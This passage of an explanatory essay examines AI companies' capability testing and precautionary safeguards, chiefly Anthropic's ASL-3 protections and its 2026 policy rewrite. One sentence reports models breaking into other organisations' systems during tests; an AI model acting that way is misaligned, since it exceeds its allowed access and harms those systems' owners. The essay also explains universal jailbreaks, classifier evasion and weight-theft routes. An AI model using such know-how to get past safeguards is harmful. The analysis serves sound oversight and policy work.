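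Other evidence was thinner. SecureBio had written questions about creative ways to engineer harmless organisms, as a weak stand-in for inventing a new weapon. It expected experts to score about 10%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had apparently already scored higher, but the test had no measured human baseline and no clear pass mark. Anthropic declined to treat it as strong evidence that Opus was below the threshold, partly because if models improved in small steps, it could be hard to tell when one had crossed it. That was sensible, but it left fewer tests to support the verdict.

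Anthropic continued its tests for ruling out ASL-4 with the next release, Claude Opus 4.1, and the August 2025 system card has a section on them. Anthropic reported in its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but still judged that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for *novel* chemical or biological weapons. The precautions already in place don't settle that question, because Anthropic designed them for a less demanding threat.

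Caution was also much easier at the lower threshold. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Anthropic had prepared its ASL-3 safeguards in advance, so it could switch them on when the tests on Opus 4 came out unclear. It couldn't do the same at the next threshold, because its policy left the ASL-4 safeguards to be described in a future update. A developer that can't rule out a danger and has no stronger safeguards must withhold the model, break its rule, or look for reasons to think the danger is absent.

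A precaution in one field also doesn't settle disputes over verdicts in other fields, such as OpenAI's verdict on AI self-improvement. In cybersecurity, OpenAI has no higher threshold left to rule out for Astra, so the whole argument there depends on whether the safeguards work.

### Who can get around the safeguards?

Anthropic designed its ASL-3 protections for public use to stop people who want help with a long, end-to-end weapons project. The protections aren't meant to block single, commonly available facts, such as the chemical formula for sarin, or misuse unrelated to these weapons. Allowing such facts is defensible, since a formula alone doesn't give anyone a weapon. But the narrow scope means that a precaution in biology doesn't protect against a hacking ability that the company's testers have underestimated.

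Company staff may also have access to versions without the public safeguards. Anthropic's 2025 policy counted employees as users its deployment standard had to cover, but it called for tests against attackers only on "generally accessible systems". A filter that blocks weapons questions would do little to reduce the danger from a model that speeds up AI research inside the company. For that danger, the policy relied on security and on a written case that the company had reduced the risks from models pursuing their own goals. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests.

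Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's filters. Anthropic introduced more than 100 security controls under ASL-3. One requires two people to authorise access to the weights. Another limits how quickly data can leave the secure computers, so that copying a file as large as the weights takes time. Anthropic called these limits preliminary and expected them to become tight enough to make an undetected theft very difficult.

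The security standard covers criminal hackers, terrorists, corporate spies and state programmes that attack many targets at once. It leaves out state programmes that target Anthropic specifically, about ten other groups with similar resources, and insiders who have or can request access to the systems that hold the weights. Anthropic said it left out the state programmes and the ten or so groups because it expected the follow-up assessment for the next threshold to confirm that the model wouldn't meaningfully increase their ability to do harm. If weak elicitation made that assessment's result wrong, Anthropic would have left the weights exposed to the groups that could do the most with them.

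Precautionary safeguards may not be an option for a model with public weights. Anthropic acknowledged in its policy that users can probably bypass or remove safeguards easily by fine-tuning, so a released model might never pass the required safeguard tests. A developer that wants to publish the weights therefore has to rely on testing that rules out dangerous capabilities, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

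### Showing that the safeguards work

A company that takes a precaution still needs evidence about what a determined person can get out of the protected model. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, assessed ChatGPT agent in *Risky Business*. The assessment praises OpenAI for classifying the system as High without definitive evidence, but treats whether the safeguards can prevent misuse as a separate, open question.

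Anthropic protects Opus 4 with classifiers, separate AI systems that read the model's inputs and outputs and block a narrow class of harmful material. The company reports in its system card that the classifiers blocked every harmful response when it re-ran biology-related requests with them on. This is encouraging but doesn't show much, because the requests were simple and plainly broke the rules, while an attacker would disguise a harmful request.

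Anthropic worries most about universal jailbreaks, which are tricks that get past the safeguards for almost any request. A simple calculation shows why. Suppose a weapons project needs 20 forbidden answers, and the classifiers miss one forbidden request in ten. If the misses are independent, an attacker who keeps trying will need about 200 requests and will trigger about 180 blocks. That gives the company many chances to notice him and close his account. With a universal jailbreak, he may need only 20 requests and trigger no blocks.

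The policy therefore required Anthropic to show through testing that realistic attackers were highly unlikely to extract dangerous help consistently, and that it would find and fix jailbreaks quickly. The policy didn't specify how many hours testers should work or what result would count as a failure. Anthropic explained that the right standard would depend on how well it monitored the model and how fast it could respond.

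Safeguard tests have the same logical weakness as capability tests. If testers fail to break a safeguard, they show only that they failed, and someone with more time or a better idea may succeed. A critic who thinks a company tries too little to draw out dangerous abilities has reason to ask whether it also tries too little to break its own filters. A developer that adds safeguards replaces the claim that nobody can get the model to do harm with the same claim about the protected model.

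Still, outsiders can check claims about safeguards more easily than claims about abilities, at least for the public product. Most of them can't get a version of Claude without refusals, but anyone with an account can try to get past the public version's safeguards. Anthropic pays people to report successful jailbreaks and says the programme has hundreds of participants. A company can also improve a filter after release, but it can't remove an ability from a stolen model.

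### Anthropic's 2026 rewrite

As Anthropic's models improved, precautions became harder to combine with the rest of its policy. On 24 February 2026, the company published version 3.0, which gave up the system of escalating safeguards. Anthropic said it had expected to see clearly when models crossed its thresholds, which would help persuade governments and other companies to act. Instead, models had entered a "zone of ambiguity", where the company could no longer make a strong argument that the risk was low but couldn't show that it was high either.

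Anthropic's main example was biology, where its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly. It had supported a long laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. The stronger safeguards that Anthropic adopted as a precaution in May 2025 protected Opus 4, but nine months later the company still couldn't say whether the model had needed them.

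Anthropic also doubted that it could meet the requirements at higher levels on its own. It had found ASL-3 affordable, but it cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which judged that security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 so that its requirements were easy to meet, but thought this would defeat the policy's purpose.

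Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, set out the main changes. They work at GovAI, which studies the governance of AI.

- Anthropic keeps its ASL-3 protections for chemical and biological weapons whatever its competitors do.
- It recommends stronger measures, such as security against state attackers, to the whole industry, but no longer commits to all of them alone.
- It dropped the language implying that it would pause if it couldn't keep risks acceptable.
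- It publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it doesn't treat as hard commitments, and regular Risk Reports on the overall danger from its models.

Holden Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's rewrite of the policy, was franker about the old version's effects, speaking for himself. The company's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that models would cross the next thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to have the required protections ready by then without stopping or drastically slowing development. Announcing that a model had crossed a threshold could therefore badly damage the company, and he expected little public benefit because competitors would carry on. He felt enormous pressure to conclude that Anthropic's models lacked the dangerous abilities, though he didn't think the company had made unreasonable decisions as a result.

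This pressure matters to the elicitation dispute because a company can test less thoroughly without lying about its results. It can skip a round of fine-tuning, settle for the first scaffold that works, or treat an unclear score as a pass. Karnofsky doesn't say that this happened, and he had a reason to stress the old policy's faults because he led the rewrite. But a company has nothing to gain from an employee's admission that its safety rules encouraged convenient findings, which makes the admission more credible. The promise of stronger safeguards was supposed to make testing mistakes harmless, but the admission shows that it also gave Anthropic a motive to test less carefully.

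Some critics said that Anthropic employees had described the old policy to them as binding, and that a company hasn't committed to anything if it can rewrite a rule once it becomes burdensome. Others considered the promise to stop central to the policy and didn't accept that removing it was an ordinary revision. Karnofsky replied that he had always expected the first version to change a great deal. He had hoped such policies would lead to regulation and had not counted on companies pausing voluntarily.

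Williams and Freund were less hostile. They disliked the change at first, mainly because it makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They came to think that honesty about real limits was better than a promise the company wouldn't keep. They also pointed out that an escape clause had always let the company lower its standards if competitors did. But they noted that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and mostly reviews itself, and they feared that other companies would copy the weaker commitments without the added transparency.

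Both sides have a point about elicitation. Without the threat of a pause, Anthropic has less reason to avoid finding a dangerous ability, but also less reason to look for one, because the discovery has fewer consequences. A critic who proved that a model had crossed a threshold could demand specific safeguards under the old policy, whereas under the new one the critic can demand that Anthropic correct its report.

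### Elicitation in an overall risk estimate

A Risk Report combines what a model can do with how well the company protects it. In a very simple version, the chance of harm from one attacker is:

chance that the model could give him what he needs × chance that he gets past the safeguards

Suppose weak elicitation leads a developer to put the chance that a model has a dangerous capability at 10% when it should be 40%. If an attacker has a 5% chance of getting past the safeguards, the developer will estimate the risk at 0.5% when it is 2%. If better safeguards cut the attacker's chance to 0.5%, the estimate will be 0.05% when the risk is 0.2%. The developer is wrong by a factor of four in both cases, but the error is much less dangerous with the better safeguards.

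If there are no safeguards, the second figure is 100%, and the developer will think the risk is 10% when it is 40%. This is roughly what happens when weights are stolen or published, or when staff use a model without safeguards. So elicitation matters less for the public product if its safeguards are good, but it matters as much as ever everywhere else.

The new system also has several thresholds of its own. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic's reports cover a model used only inside the company if Anthropic decides that the model could pose significant risks beyond those of its public models. An internal model that testers underestimate might so never appear in a report. The company's estimate of a model's ability also helps determine whether a heavily redacted report needs an outside reviewer.

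Anthropic may also argue that a model adds little to the danger that competitors' models already create. If it relies partly on such an argument to go ahead, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report. A fair comparison would require similar effort in eliciting both models' capabilities. If the company tested its own model lightly and took the competitor's published scores at face value, it could understate the danger its own model adds.
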